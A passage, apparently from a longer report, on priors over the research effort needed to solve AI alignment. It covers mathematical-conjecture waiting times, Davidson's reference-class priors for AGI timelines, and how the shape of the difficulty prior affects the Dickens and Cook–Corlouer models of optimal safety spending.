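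More data of this kind might not help much. Hisano and Sornette's list of conjectures grew by about 2% a year, so most are recent and can't yet have had long waits. They show that this growth alone makes the distribution of observed waiting times fall off at least as fast as an exponential, even if the true distribution has a far heavier tail. They also suspect that the list omits many conjectures that were proved within a few decades, since a problem often becomes famous because it stays unsolved. The data are therefore least reliable for short and long waits, which is where the rival priors disagree.

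*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* also converts waiting times into amounts of effort. According to Kwa's essay, a constant share of conjectures is solved each year while the number of mathematicians grows exponentially, so returns to mathematical effort are roughly logarithmic. More exactly, a constant yearly chance of a solution combined with exponential growth in total effort gives a Pareto distribution, with an alpha equal to the yearly chance divided by the growth rate. If effort grows by 2% a year, the two estimates imply a 19% or 29% chance per doubling. If it grows by 5%, they imply 8% or 13%. The 10% in the running example is within this range, but so are many figures that would lead a funder to a different decision.

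Forecasts for P versus NP show how easily people misuse such data. In 2010, Arbesman and Courtland used 18 solved problems to put the chance of settling it by 2024 at about 50%. Hisano and Sornette revised this to 41%, which is what a constant 1% a year gives over the 53 years from 1971 to 2024. But by 2012 the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years, and the same rate over the remaining 12 gives 11%.

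Past rates may also be a poor guide to present ones. Scientific American reports that language models began helping with the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. At first they mostly searched the literature, though in at least two cases a model constructed a valid proof of an unsolved problem with little human input. The supply of people also changed. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that many of those who became active on a website for these problems in autumn 2025 were not professional mathematicians. One was a customer-service worker who had almost finished a master's degree in mathematics. A sudden run of solutions is therefore better evidence of how fast effort is arriving than of D, and a record kept in years can't separate the two.

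### Davidson's reference classes

Davidson's report uses past problems more modestly, to correct a prior that contains too little information. If each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 counts as a trial, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036. In 1956, the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI within one year and a 91% chance within ten. Counting months instead of years as trials raises the 91% to 99%, although nothing about AI has changed.

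Davidson replaces the rule with four inputs that the planner chooses: when serious work began, what counts as a trial, the chance that the first trial succeeds, and how quickly failure should lower that chance. He expresses the last input as a number of imaginary earlier successes. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives an example in which 100 failures lower a starting chance of 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 with one imaginary success, but only to 1 in 110 with ten, because ten represent much firmer confidence in the starting figure.

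The first-trial chance matters most, and he takes it from classes of past or comparable projects:

| Reference class | Suggested chance in the first year | Davidson's view of its relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious field is trying to build | Above 1 in 3,000, perhaps 1 in 300 or 1 in 50 | Most informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat informative |
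| High-impact technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1 in 100, or below 1 in 300 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least informative |

Mathematical conjectures are the reference class with the best data, but they are also the least relevant, and Davidson calls all the reference-class arguments fairly weak. He settles on a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, within a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. After also counting trials by researcher-years and by computation, his overall estimate in 2021 was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. Using reference classes therefore gives less than half the probability that Laplace's rule does, but it leaves a lot of room for judgement.

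For alignment, the definition of a trial matters as much as the reference class. Suppose each researcher-year is a trial, with one imaginary success. To give the next doubling of effort a 10% chance of success, the planner needs a first-trial chance of about 1 in 80,000. This commits her to a 50% chance of success by 100,000 researcher-years and 92% by 1 million, so she is no longer uncertain about the order of magnitude. Davidson defines trials as percentage increases in total effort to avoid this problem.

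If each trial is instead a 1% increase in effort, and she gives the first tenfold increase the same 25% chance of success as the log-uniform prior does, the next doubling now has a 7% chance. The chance of success by 1 million is 33%, and the chance that the total is above 10 million is 57%. The tail is heavier than the Pareto's because here failure lowers the chance of success per doubling.

Someone could gather reference classes for alignment, such as efforts to make other technologies safe, but would need to know how many researcher-years each effort took. Dearnaley's rough figures cover only three projects, one of them unfinished. For now, a planner can use the method to rule out absurd priors, but not to determine which of the reasonable ones is right.

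### Spending models, and the decisions that depend on shape

Two models of philanthropic spending use a prior on the difficulty of AI safety. In both, AGI arrives at an uncertain date, and things go well only if enough work has been done by then. The funder never observes success or failure before AGI arrives, so unlike the planner, she doesn't rule out low values of D. Under the log-uniform prior, such a funder would assign a 25% chance to 10,000 researcher-years already being enough.

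In Dickens's model, a funder chooses once a decade how much to spend on research and how much to invest. The spending required has a log-normal prior, and the chance of success is the probability that this amount is no more than the total spent so far. The funder also values the capital left over if AGI turns out well. With a median AGI date of 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% of capital a year. If the median is ten years away, the best rate starts at 5%, and if it is a century away, the funder spends nothing for the first 50 years. Dickens varied the dates but kept the log-normal shape, so these results show the effect of deadlines and provide little evidence about the effect of the prior.

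In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) use a different curve. Their funder buys both research and influence over AI developers, which combine into a single level of preparedness, S. If AGI arrives when preparedness is S, the chance of success is

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))),

where S₀ is the level that gives an even chance and l sets how steep the curve is. (Their technical description leaves out the reciprocal, but their simplified version of the model includes it.) The funder sets the difficulty by choosing l and the chance of success if AGI arrived this year. The last three columns give the best average share of capital to spend each year until 2030, for different median dates of AGI.

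| Difficulty | Success if AGI arrived now | l | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 0.20 | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 10% | 0.10 | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 4% | 0.05 | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

If alignment is harder, funders should spend faster when AGI is near and slower when it is far off. Cook and Corlouer find that richer funders should also spend faster, and they attribute this mainly to the S-shaped curve. A funder who can reach the steep middle of the curve in time should spend quickly to get there, while one stuck on the flat early part may do better to save. A log-uniform prior doesn't give funders this reason to wait, because the return on an extra researcher-year is highest at the start and falls for most of the range.

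Their S-curve is drawn on a linear scale, which is a strong assumption. If preparedness were simply researcher-years, with a 10% chance of success at 10,000 and 50% at 100,000, the formula would give 90% at 190,000 and 99% at 288,000. The log-uniform prior, before any evidence of failure, gives 57% at 190,000. Their model reduces this problem by assuming strongly diminishing returns to each year's spending, but someone who doesn't know the order of magnitude of D should still hesitate to save money for a steep section that may not exist.

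The models also differ in their overall spending rates, which never exceed 5% a year in Dickens's model and rarely fall below that in Cook and Corlouer's. The shapes of the priors don't fully explain this gap, because the funders in the two models have different goals. Dickens reports that in an earlier version of his model, where the funder sought only to minimise extinction risk, it spent a much larger share of its capital each decade. A commenter argued that this version was better because leftover capital matters little compared with whether AGI goes well.

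Cook and Corlouer point out that adding worlds in which success or failure is certain doesn't change the best spending schedule, because spending makes no difference in those worlds. A funder with a fixed budget for AI safety can therefore ignore the probability that alignment is impossible when deciding how fast to spend. That probability does matter to a funder still choosing between AI safety and another cause, because a 25% chance that alignment is impossible reduces the expected value of the research by a quarter.

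The far tail matters most to people considering how long to delay superintelligence. Suppose an international agreement would let the field, with a great deal of AI labour, complete a billion researcher-years of work instead of 10 million before anyone builds superintelligence. The chance of success would rise by 5 percentage points under the log-normal prior and 18 under the Pareto, but would not change under the log-uniform prior or the mixture.
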